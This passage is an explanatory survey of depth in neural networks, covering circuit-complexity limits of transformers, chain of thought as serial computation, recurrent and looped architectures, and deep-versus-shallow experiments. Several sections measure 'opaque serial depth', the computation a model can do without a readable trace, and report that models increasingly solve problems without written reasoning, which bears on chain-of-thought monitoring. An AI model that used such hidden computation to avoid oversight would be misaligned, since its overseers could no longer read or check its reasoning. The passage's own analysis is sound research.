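All these limits concern exact answers on inputs of every length. A model with a fixed maximum input length could still solve such problems on every input it can receive. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested using trained transformers to test conjectures about circuits. If a transformer learned a candidate problem and made no errors on harder instances than those in its training, this would hint that the problem is in TC0. Their later work makes such a hint look weak, because a moderate number of layers is enough for very long inputs.

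### Depth that grows with log n

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer with 4·log₂ n + 5 layers, with log₂ n rounded up, can run any finite automaton on n symbols. The transformer merges neighbouring blocks in rounds, like the parallel method for automata described earlier. It can therefore compose n permutations of five objects, because the automaton's state can be the current permutation.

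The formula covers strings of 64 symbols with 32 layers, 262,144 symbols with 80 layers, and about 8.4 million symbols with 100 layers. A problem can therefore be outside TC0 and still be solvable by an ordinary language model at every practical length.

The same construction works for a looped transformer, which runs one block of layers repeatedly with the same weights. It needs 8 layers per round instead of 4, partly because it must compute which positions take part in each round, while a transformer with separate weights for each layer can store that information.

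A transformer of logarithmic depth can also solve graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. For every pair of points i and j, the transformer determines whether a path of at most 1 step connects them, then 2 steps, then 4, and so on. Each doubling takes two layers. One layer checks, for every possible midpoint k, whether short enough paths lead from i to k and from k to j, and the other checks whether any midpoint worked. A network of n points requires 18 + 2·log₂ n layers, so a 32-layer model can handle 128 points. However, it needs n³ blank tokens to hold the results for all triples, or about 2.1 million for 128 points. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 80 layers would be enough for 2.1 billion points, but the model would then need about 10^28 blank tokens.

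Extra width cannot replace the extra layers unless the theorists' conjectures are wrong. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 even if the size of its vectors or the number of blank tokens grows polynomially with n, so it would need more than polynomial width to solve a problem outside TC0.

They tested this trade by training transformers to compose permutations of five objects (only the 60 even ones) on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations. For each model they recorded the longest position at which it still gave at least 95% correct answers. With width 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, this length fitted the formula

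layers = 4.8·log₂(length) − 15.8.

By this formula, 6 layers can handle a length of about 23 and 24 layers a length of about 310. The theoretical construction uses 25 layers for 32 symbols, so the trained models needed far fewer layers, although the number of layers per doubling of length is similar.

With 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024, the length followed 7.2·log₂(width) − 41.7. If this trend held, a 6-layer model would need a width of about 2^49 to match the 24-layer one, but the extrapolation is shaky because the four widths tested only covered lengths from about 9 to 30. The theorem requires faster than polynomial growth, but it doesn't require growth as fast as 2^n, and a circuit of small fixed depth and size about 2^(c√n), for some constant c, could compose the permutations in blocks.

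A transformer of polylogarithmic depth and polynomial width can solve only problems in NC, so it cannot solve P-complete problems, such as evaluating arbitrary circuits, unless P = NC.

### Written tokens as serial steps

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. After each forward pass, it adds the new token to the text and runs again on the result, so information from the last layer of one pass reaches the first layer of the next. Within a single pass, information can only move up through the layers or across to later positions.

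In chain of thought, the model writes intermediate results before it answers, and each later pass can read them. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant depth that writes T tokens can compute any function that has a Boolean circuit with T gates. This holds even if the model's numbers have constant precision and its vectors have only about log n entries, where n is the input length.

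Suppose the input bits are x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, and the circuit computes x₁ AND x₂, takes the OR of the result with x₃, and reverses the outcome. The model can write the value of one gate per token:

1. In the first pass, attention fetches the tokens x₁ and x₂, and the feedforward stage computes ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0. The model writes 0.
2. In the second pass, attention fetches the 0 just written and the input x₃. The OR of the two is 1, and the model writes 1.
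3. In the third pass, attention fetches that 1, and the model writes its opposite, 0, which is the answer.

On each pass, the model needs the locations of the earlier tokens it will fetch. Its position encoding, a vector added to each token to mark its place in the sequence, can store the type of the next gate and the addresses of the gate's inputs. An address can be a binary number written with 1 and −1. With three-digit addresses, the inner product of (1, −1, 1) with itself is 3, and its inner product with any other address is at most 1. Attention weights grow exponentially with this score, so if the scores are multiplied by 10, the right position gets at least e^20, or about 485 million, times the weight of any wrong one. A million positions need 20-digit addresses, and in general the vectors need about log n entries.

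This construction stores the circuit in the weights, so the model can be different for each input length, and transformers that write polynomially many tokens can solve every problem in P/poly. If a polynomial-time program must generate the weights, these transformers solve exactly the problems in P, because they can write out the gates of the grid circuit for any polynomial-time program, and an ordinary computer can simulate all their passes in polynomial time.

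Li and colleagues show that a chain of thought with only logarithmically many tokens does not take a constant-precision transformer beyond AC0, and the same holds for TC0 at the higher precision that Merrill and Sabharwal assume. A circuit can check every possible chain of this length at the same time because there are few of them. Twenty binary tokens, for example, form about a million different chains. For each chain, the circuit tests whether every token is the one the model would have written after the tokens before it. Each test takes one forward pass, and the tests run in parallel, so the total depth is constant. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer.

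*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a chain as long as the input does give transformers more power on sequential problems. For example, a transformer can simulate a finite automaton by writing the current state after each symbol. In experiments, Li and colleagues trained small transformers on parity-like addition, composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits. Without a chain, one layer was enough for parity. On the other three tasks, models without a chain needed very many layers or failed, while models with a chain succeeded with a few layers.

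### Where P versus NC comes in

Writing k tokens in sequence takes a circuit about k times as deep as one pass. A model of polynomial width with a fixed number of layers therefore still computes a function in NC when it writes (log n)² tokens. If P ≠ NC, a model of polynomial width can solve a P-complete problem only if its number of tokens or layers grows faster than any power of log n.

If instead P = NC, every task that a transformer can solve with a long chain of thought could be solved in a single pass by some model with polylogarithmically many layers and polynomial width. A fixed number of layers would be enough only if P = TC0, which might still be false.

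If polynomially many copies of a model work in parallel and read each other's output after each round, then a computation with polylogarithmically many rounds is still in NC. So if P ≠ NC, there are tasks that one model can solve with a polynomially long chain of thought but that polynomially many cooperating copies cannot solve in polylogarithmically many rounds.

### Counting the steps

A model with 100 layers that answers with a single token does at most 100 layers of computation in a row. If it first writes 10,000 tokens, it runs 10,001 times and can do up to 1,000,100 layers of computation in a row.

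The number of layers is a rough unit, because a layer has several operations and adding thousands of numbers takes more than one step with two-input gates. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use gates that compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. They estimate the depth of one pass through a standard transformer as

L·(4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

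where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the vectors, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the logarithms are rounded up. With d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, each layer has depth 48 + 17 + 17 = 82.

| 100-layer model | Layers in a row | Two-input operations in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 100 | 8,200 |
| Writes 10,000 tokens first | 1,000,100 | About 82 million |

These are upper limits on how much serial work the model can do. In the gate-by-gate construction, each token evaluates only one gate, so 10,000 tokens evaluate a circuit of 10,000 gates, even if the gates form a single line. Tokens also carry little information. One token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, so 10,000 tokens carry at most 170,000 bits, while a single vector inside the model has 65,536 bits.

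The same calculation measures how much a model can compute without leaving a readable trace. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computational path that does not pass through something people can interpret, such as written text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind worked out upper bounds by hand for the Gemma 3 models. The bound is 4,490 for the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, and 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. Text length accounts for only 340 of the 11,662 because the bound depends on the logarithm of the length.

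Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with a depth above 17,000 among those that reason in text, and the depth of such models has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have instead added serial computation by letting models write more text.

Opaque serial depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens in parallel and then revises the draft repeatedly. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its opaque serial depth is at most 23,571 if the intermediate drafts count as readable and 608,016 if they don't. The figure for the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, is 21,235. To settle such cases before training starts, Sheffield and colleagues count a piece of text as a break in the path only if the model learned to produce it by imitating human-readable material, its vocabulary has not grown beyond that material,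 and nobody has changed the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data. Under this rule, text still counts even if further training has made it hard to understand.

### Architectures that carry a state

Transformers are quick to train partly because each layer processes all the tokens of a training text at once. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated in 2022 that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, and they called this the parallelism tradeoff. Recurrent models are a natural test because they read a text from left to right and update a state after each token. The table compares models with a fixed number L of layers that read T tokens in one pass, ignoring the small circuits needed for each arithmetic step.

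| Architecture | Steps in a row | What one pass can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | L | Only problems in TC0 |
| State-space model with separate coordinates | L | Only problems in TC0 |
| Linear recurrence with full matrices | L·log T | Some NC1-complete problems |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | L + T | Some P-complete problems, if the state can grow |
| Transformer looped k times | k·L | Only TC0 if k is fixed; more if k grows with log T |

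State-space models such as Mamba update each coordinate of the state separately, by the rule h_t = a_t·h_(t−1) + b_t, where a_t and b_t depend on the current token but not on the state. Unrolling the rule makes h_t a sum of terms, each of which is some b_j multiplied by all the later a's. Threshold circuits can compute these products and add them in constant depth, so in exact arithmetic a fixed number of such layers stays in TC0, and carrying a state from token to token adds no serial depth.

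If the state is a vector and a_t is a full matrix, a single layer can also compose permutations of five objects, because the state can list the objects and each matrix can rearrange them. A fixed-depth transformer cannot do this for inputs of every length unless TC0 = NC1. Training can still be parallelized because the matrices can be multiplied in pairs, as in the chain of linear steps described earlier.

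DeltaNet models restrict each matrix to the identity minus a multiple of the outer product of a unit vector with itself. If the multiple can be as large as 2, such a matrix can swap two objects, and swaps generate every permutation. Sheffield and colleagues report that Kimi-K3, an open-weight model that uses a gated version of DeltaNet, has a much higher depth per layer than standard transformers, which they consider somewhat concerning for oversight. They attribute the similarly high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in their definition, since it comes from long chains of operations that each take very little computation.

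A nonlinear recurrent network computes h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t), where f can be any small neural network. A state of 1,000 16-bit numbers has 2^16,000 possible values, which is too many to merge steps in advance, as with repeated squaring. For a fixed state size, the network is formally a finite automaton and in NC1, but the parallel circuit would be impractically large. If the state can have polynomially many bits, the network can carry out one step of an ordinary computer per token, and its task can be P-complete. The 2026 paper *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* proves that linear recurrent networks fall in a class of logarithmic-depth arithmetic circuits and that nonlinear ones can solve P-complete problems with polynomially long numbers.

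The parallelism tradeoff is therefore only approximate. Linear recurrences are almost as easy to train in parallel as transformers, needing a logarithmic rather than constant number of rounds. They can probably also solve problems that one pass of a fixed-depth transformer cannot. But if P ≠ NC, an architecture that can solve P-complete problems in one pass cannot be trained efficiently in parallel.

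A transformer whose layers are looped can still be trained in parallel across tokens, but a block that runs four times takes four times as long. Looping also raises the opaque serial depth in proportion, though a 60-layer block that runs twice is no deeper than an ordinary 120-layer model. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses this technique, under the name recurrent depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes the response of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

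Some experimental models feed a vector back into the first layer instead of a written token. With 100 layers and 10,000 steps, the path has a million layers, as with written text, but none of it is readable, so the opaque serial depth is 10,000 times that of one pass. Each step also passes on thousands of numbers instead of a token's 17 bits. End-to-end training has to go through these steps in order, whereas a model that imitates written reasoning can train on all the tokens of a text at once.

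### Tests without written reasoning

Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* bears on how much of this depth models use. It tested them on questions that require looking up several facts in sequence, without written reasoning. One two-step question is who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The model has to recall that the number is 43 before it can recall the winner for 1943. Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

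| Model | Two facts in sequence | Three facts in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On questions with four facts in sequence, every model scored at or near chance. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered one three-step question that required finding the atomic number of lanthanum (57), adding 1900 to get a year, and giving the day of the month on which that year's Nobel laureate in literature was born. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so he supplied the start of its reply and counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. He sees a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

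Facts that a model can look up in parallel are much easier. Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time when adding two numbers such as an atomic number and the age at which someone died. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which adds one more step, it was right 36% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 85.7% to 7.3% between the same two tasks.

The limit here seems to be recalling facts from the weights, not the number of layers. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 followed two or three links perfectly and four links more than 75% of the time. Recall may be difficult because a model stores many facts in its middle layers, so by the time it has computed the first answer, it has already passed the layers that hold the second fact.

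Greenblatt also added filler, text that counts from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. Each filler token gives the layers another position at which to compute, without adding information or layers, so in the theory's terms filler adds width. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, it raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition mathematics. Models released before 2024 had not benefited from filler. Gains from width on short problems are compatible with the TC0 theorems, which limit what width can do only as inputs grow.

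Later models do far more without writing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve with no written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the earlier models reached about 6 minutes at most. These times are estimates of difficulty and do not translate into serial steps, because much of a student's time may go into trying approaches that a network can try in parallel.

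Greater depth may explain part of Astra's lead. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best earlier models were somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. But other factors also help. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without a chain of thought if their initial training made them better at predicting text, and after some architecture changes. GPT-4 had at least half of Astra's depth but answered fewer than one in ten of Greenblatt's two-step questions.

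## Experiments comparing deep and shallow trained models

Deep networks usually outperform shallow ones in experiments, but the size of the gap depends on what the experimenters hold constant. A network with D layers of width w has roughly D·w² parameters (adjustable weights), and *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the same estimate for transformers. Doubling the depth therefore doubles both the parameters and the computation if the width is fixed, but makes each layer about 30% narrower if the number of parameters is fixed. Other experiments fix the training data or the number of layers that run.

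### Shallow networks that copy deep ones

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) tested whether a network with one hidden layer can learn the same function as a deep one. They trained both kinds of network to identify the sounds in TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech. When both were trained on the usual labels and had about 12 million parameters, the shallow network made more errors. Enlarging it to 180 million parameters did not help.

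They then trained shallow networks to copy the averaged output of an ensemble of nine deep ones. For each piece of speech, the ensemble gives a score to each of 183 possible labels. The original label only identifies the right answer, while the scores also show which wrong answers are nearly right. The shallow networks learned to reproduce these scores on the same 1.1 million training examples.

| Network | Trained on | Parameters | Error rate |
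|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer | Labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| 1 hidden layer | Labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| 3 hidden layers | Labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| 1 hidden layer | Ensemble's scores | 12 million | 21.6% |
| 1 hidden layer | Ensemble's scores | 180 million | 20.0% |
| 1 convolutional and 3 hidden layers | Labels | 13 million | 19.5% |

With 12 million parameters, the shallow copy was slightly more accurate than the network with three hidden layers. One hidden layer was therefore enough to represent a function that accurate, and the original gap came from learning. Matching the convolutional network took far more parameters. (A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the input.)

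Copying works less well for images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Ba and Caruana's shallow copy needed a convolutional layer and 30 times as many parameters as the deep network. In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) repeated the test with equal numbers of parameters. They trained an ensemble of 16 deep convolutional networks, which classified 93.8% of test images correctly, and then trained smaller networks of various depths to copy its scores. For each design, an automated search chose the learning rate, the layer sizes and other settings.

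| Layers in the copying network | Accuracy with 1 million parameters | Accuracy with 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, no convolution | 65.8% | 70.2% |
| 5 hidden layers, no convolution | 66.4% | 71.5% |
| 1 convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| 4 convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% |

A network with two convolutional layers and 1 million parameters was slightly more accurate than one with a single convolutional layer and 31.6 million parameters. Each convolutional network also had one non-convolutional hidden layer. Adding layers to networks without convolution barely improved accuracy.

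Training networks to copy the ensemble narrowed the gap between shallow and deep networks. At 10 million parameters, networks trained on the labels scored 84.6% with one convolutional layer and 91.75% with four, a gap of about 7 percentage points. Networks trained to copy the ensemble scored 87.3% and 92.6%, a gap of about 5 points. Difficulty in learning from the labels therefore accounted for about a quarter of the original gap.

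The remaining 5 points are harder to interpret. If a shallow network copies a deep one, suitable weights exist, but if it fails, training may have missed them. Urban and colleagues make this point and used the automated search to reduce the risk, but no search can eliminate it.

Every CIFAR-10 image also has the same size, 3,072 numbers, whereas a depth separation concerns how the required width grows with input length. A shallow network that needs 30 times more parameters than a deep one for these images might need 30 times more at every image size, or the ratio might grow exponentially with image size.

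### Reinforcement learning with up to 1,024 layers

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, typically uses networks with only 2 to 5 layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained much deeper ones to steer simulated robots towards a goal. Their algorithm learns to recognise which later states belong to the same attempt as an earlier one. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spends near its goal. All the networks in the table have width 256.

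| Task | Depth 4 | Depth 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushes an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot in a big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid reaches a goal | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |

Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over the wall in the U-shaped maze, and 1,024 layers gave further gains.

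A 64-layer network has about 16 times as many parameters as a 4-layer network of the same width, and on the basic humanoid task it took 11 hours to train instead of 1.5. But the extra parameters alone do not explain the gain from depth. In the three tasks where Wang and colleagues compared depth with width, 8 layers of width 256 did better than 4 layers of any width up to 2,048, even though the 8-layer network has about a thirtieth as many parameters as the widest 4-layer network by the D·w² estimate.

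The training data also differed, because an agent that moves better sees more of its surroundings. To hold the data equal, Wang and colleagues had one network collect all the experience while a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. When the collecting network was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three tasks. When the collecting network had only 4 layers, both learners did about equally badly. Depth therefore helped the agents both gather better data and learn more from the same data.

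The gains from depth depend on the training method and the activation function. Several standard algorithms, including SAC and TD3, did not improve with more than 4 layers. When the main algorithm was trained on a fixed set of recorded data, it performed much worse with 64 layers than with 4 in two of three tests. Replacing the smooth activation function with ReLU also reduced the benefit of depth.

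These failures must come from learning, since the deeper networks can represent everything the shallower ones can. Each block of four layers adds its output to its input, so a 64-layer network can compute the same function as a 4-layer one if all but one of its blocks output 0.

### Depth against width in language models

Language models have grown much more in width than in depth. The table lists the number of layers and the width (the length of each token's vector) for some models with public weights.

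| Model | Year | Layers | Vector length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (largest version) | 2019 | 48 | 1,600 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 126 | 16,384 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 61 | 7,168 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 94 | 4,096 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 61 | 7,168 |

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. It has 2.6 times as many layers, and its vectors are 10 times as long. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2 add parameters without adding layers by splitting the feedforward stage into many parallel blocks, only a few of which run for each token.

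Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared 132 open models on a public leaderboard and found that deeper models tended to perform better, even after they controlled for other measures of scale. But this is only a correlation between finished models, whose developers chose the depth together with everything else.

Ouyang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Loopback Transformer*, trained transformers with 16 to 64 layers on the same amount of text, making the deeper ones narrower to keep the number of parameters nearly equal. They measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the correct next token (a word or part of a word). Models with 24 layers had the lowest loss at both sizes tested, 374 million and 778 million parameters. With 64 layers, the loss was 0.076 higher at the smaller size and 0.035 higher at the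 larger, so these models gave the correct next token about 7% and 3% less probability on average.

*The Depth Delusion* (2026) reports a similar result for larger models. A model with 32 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and 6.9 billion parameters had a loss of 2.298. One with 64 layers, vectors of length 2,896 and 7.1 billion parameters had a loss of 2.417, which corresponds to giving the correct token about 11% less probability. The paper says the deeper model's extra parameters are "zombies" that are not learning, but comparing two models cannot establish this.

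The same paper recommends making a model 1.3 times as deep and 2.2 times as wide for every tenfold increase in computation. By this rule, a model ten times as wide should be about 2.3 times as deep, which is close to the change from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1.

Very shallow models can still gain from extra layers. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) enlarges a 12-layer model with vectors of length 768 in two ways, using the same training text. Adding 6 layers reduced the loss more per added parameter than lengthening the vectors to 1,152. The paper warns against concluding that depth is generally better than width. Its result is consistent with that of Ouyang and colleagues if the best depth for small models is near 24 layers, since 18 layers is closer to that than 12.

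In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) trained models with wide early and late layers and narrow middle ones. At sizes from 200 million to 2 billion parameters, these models had a lower loss than uniform-width models with the same number of parameters, and they needed about 22% less computation to reach the same loss. The best depth may therefore differ between uniform-width models and models whose layers vary in width.

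### How language models use their layers

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, so researchers can skip a layer by leaving the vector unchanged and then measure how much the later layers' outputs change. Csordás and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, on school mathematics problems.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the outputs of many later layers. Skipping one in the second half affected the prediction of the next token, but had little effect on later layers and almost none on what the model computed at later positions in the text. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities for the next token, using information the first half has already gathered.

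They also tested whether models use more layers for harder questions. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its effect on later computation, so a model that used its late layers more would have a higher average. The average did not rise with the number of facts a question required the model to combine, or with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems.

Finally, they compared two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's vectors from the smaller model's. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative position, such as the middle of each model. This suggests that the larger model spreads a similar computation over more layers instead of adding new steps at the end.

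*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same underuse of depth in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. It also notes that researchers still need better measures of how much depth a model uses.

This evidence is limited. Most of the layer-skipping results come from ten problems, and the tests of difficulty used 20 examples per level. Two models can have similar vectors at the same relative depth without computing the same things. Greenblatt's tests show that models released since then can answer many more questions that require several facts without writing out any reasoning, so they may use their layers differently.

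Training seems to be part of the cause. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on generated mathematics problems, and these models did use later layers for later steps. The effect was stronger when the models learned to predict only the answers. Ordinary language models must also predict the questions, which are mostly unpredictable, and this may take up capacity they could use for longer computations.

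### Looped models

Looping a transformer's layers adds depth without adding parameters. Ouyang and colleagues use a layout from the Huginn model (Geiping et al., 2025), in which the first and last few layers run once and a middle block repeats.

Ouyang and colleagues compared looped and ordinary models that trained on the same amount of text and ran the same number of layers. At the smallest size, with 20 layers run, the ordinary model had 142 million parameters in its layers and a loss of 2.623. A simple looped model with 57 million had a loss of 2.680. A Loopback model, in which each step can use a weighted combination of all the earlier steps' outputs, also had 57 million parameters. Its loss was 2.619, slightly lower than the ordinary model's. Loopback also had a lower loss than ordinary models at four larger sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, with 56% to 75% as many parameters. At the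 larger sizes, they trained each model only once.

Much of the benefit of depth in these models therefore comes from running more steps, even when the steps share weights. Sharing weights also seems to make great depth easier to use. In the experiment with 374 million parameters, the Loopback model's advantage over the ordinary one grew from 0.003 with 16 layers to 0.073 with 64.

Running a looped model for more loops than in training usually makes the results worse, although in principle the model could use extra loops on harder problems. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, going from two loops to four raised the loss of the 374-million-parameter Loopback model by 0.074 and that of the simple looped model by 0.270. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) also describes the effect of extra loops as unreliable, especially in the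 Ouro family of looped models.

Looped models look less attractive when they are compared with ordinary models at equal computation instead of equal parameters. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, trained an Ouro model with 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers to answer multiple-choice questions, running its layers up to eight times. It scored 72.0% on about 10,000 test questions, compared with 58.4% for an ordinary model with the same number of layers and the same vector length. But Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary model with three times as many parameters, scored 73.8% and used less than a third of the computing time.

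Gan and colleagues also found that the loops helped only because the original model had learned to loop during its initial training. Adding loops to an ordinary model after training did not improve it.

### Tasks with a known number of steps

Gan and colleagues wrote two tasks with an adjustable number of steps, k. In a liar chain, the first person is honest, and each later person says that the one before tells the truth or lies. The question is whether the last person tells the truth. In the other task, five people swap objects in pairs, and the question is who ends up with a given object. The researchers trained the models on up to 8 steps and tested them on up to 16.

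After one run through its 24 layers, the looped model was at least 75% accurate on liar chains of every length up to 3. It reached that accuracy on lengths up to 6 after two runs and up to 11 after four. Qwen3.5-4B, which has three times as many parameters, reached it only on lengths up to 3. On chains of 9 to 16 steps, Qwen3.5-4B scored 50%, no better than guessing, while the looped model scored 72.6% after eight runs.

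The looped model did not need more computation to outperform Qwen3.5-4B. Two runs of the looped model take less computing time than one run of Qwen, and after two runs it was already 13.7 points ahead on chains of up to 8 steps and 6.2 points ahead on swaps. Some of Qwen's weakness was due to training, since training it four times as long raised its limit on liar chains from 3 steps to 5. Even then, it only guessed on chains longer than 8.

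Neither task needs k sequential steps. The answer to a liar chain depends only on whether it contains an odd number of "lies" statements. This is parity, which threshold circuits can compute in depth 2 once they have found the statements that belong to the chain. The swapping task composes permutations of five objects, so 16 swaps can be combined in 4 rounds by merging neighbouring pairs in each round. The chain length the looped model could handle grew roughly in proportion to the number of runs, so the model probably followed the chain step by step.

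Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, varied the number of facts a model must look up in sequence. They invented 500 people connected by 20 relations, like "instructor" and "teacher", and trained a 12-layer model on all the individual facts and on some questions that combined them, such as "Who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor?" The model then had to answer new questions that combined facts, without writing intermediate steps.

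The model learned to look up the facts layer by layer. When Yao and colleagues replaced its internal vectors with those from another question, changing the first person in the chain had the largest effect in layer 1. Changing the second person mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people mattered in later layers.

The main obstacle was the amount of training data needed. For two facts, 20,000 training questions were enough. Three facts took 200,000 and four took 2 million, because the number of possible combinations of relations multiplies by 20 with each extra fact. Training on the easier questions first reduced the number needed for four facts to 100,000.

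When trained on 1 million questions, the model answered only 6.3% of the four-fact questions correctly, but when trained on 2 million it answered all of them correctly. A researcher who had stopped at 1 million could easily have concluded that 12 layers were too few.

Yao and colleagues report that the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the number of facts. They prove a lower bound of this form for the worst case, under an assumption about how the model uses attention. The bound is extremely weak for small numbers of facts. With 16-bit numbers, it would require their model to have more than one layer only for chains of more than about a million facts. For a different symbolic task, *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates that L layers can always follow chains of up to 2^(L−1) − 1 steps, or 15 steps for 5 layers.

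Experiments with at most 4 facts or 16 steps cover too small a range to show which kind of growth holds for long chains. Merrill and Sabharwal's permutation experiment, described in the previous section, comes closer to measuring growth, but its deepest model could handle sequences of only about 310 permutations.

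## Whether the practical advantage of depth requires a proved separation

Deep networks can outperform shallow ones whether or not anyone proves a depth separation. They could even do so if no separation of the kind complexity theorists study exists, because a deep network may save only a polynomial factor in size, or may simply be easier to train. Getting from the experiments to a claim about circuits takes an argument with three premises:

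1. On some task, deep networks do better than shallow ones.
2. They do better because of what they can represent, not because training works better on them.
3. As inputs get longer, no shallow network of polynomial size would catch up.

If all three are true, some function has small deep networks but no small shallow ones, which is a depth separation. If the function also takes bits and gives yes-or-no answers, the separation is a statement about circuits. Krishnan and Mossel's translation of gates into neurons shows that a function with no polynomial-size networks of constant depth is outside TC0. If "shallow" means polylogarithmic depth, the function is outside nonuniform NC.

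If depth sometimes saves more than a polynomial factor in size on Boolean tasks, then nonuniform TC0 does not contain all of P. If it did, constant-depth threshold circuits of size at most m^c, for some constant c, could evaluate any circuit from its m-bit description. The same constant depth would work for every deep circuit, so depth could never save more than a polynomial factor. For example, a deep circuit with a million gates has a description of about 40 million bits, since each gate needs two 20-bit addresses. If c were 2, a shallow circuit with about 1.6 × 10^15 gates would compute the same function.

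The experiments support the first premise only within limits. Networks with a few layers beat networks with one, but language models with 64 layers did worse than 24-layer models with the same number of parameters. The other two premises are harder to test.

### A true separation and a proved one

A true complexity separation can explain the practical advantage of depth even if no one has proved it. If some task that deep networks perform lies outside TC0, then constant-depth networks of polynomial size fail at it on long inputs, and the explanation is correct. A proof would add certainty and perhaps show how large the gap is.

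Complexity theorists often rely on unproved statements. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow defended the practice because the field lacks the tools to prove strong lower bounds. He conceded that some assumptions might be false, but thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them soon. One of his examples was the strong exponential-time hypothesis, under which deciding whether a formula with n variables can be made true takes close to 2^n steps once its clauses are long enough. Theorists had used it to argue that no algorithm can compute edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string into another, in much less than quadratic time.

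OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 refuted this hypothesis and the weaker one discussed earlier, as Computational Complexity explains. The argument about edit distance lost its support, although the refutation does not give a faster algorithm for edit distance. The claim that TC0 does not contain all of P is much more likely to hold, because if it were false, threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size could perform every polynomial-time computation. But an explanation of deep learning that depends on this claim would also lose its support if the claim were refuted.

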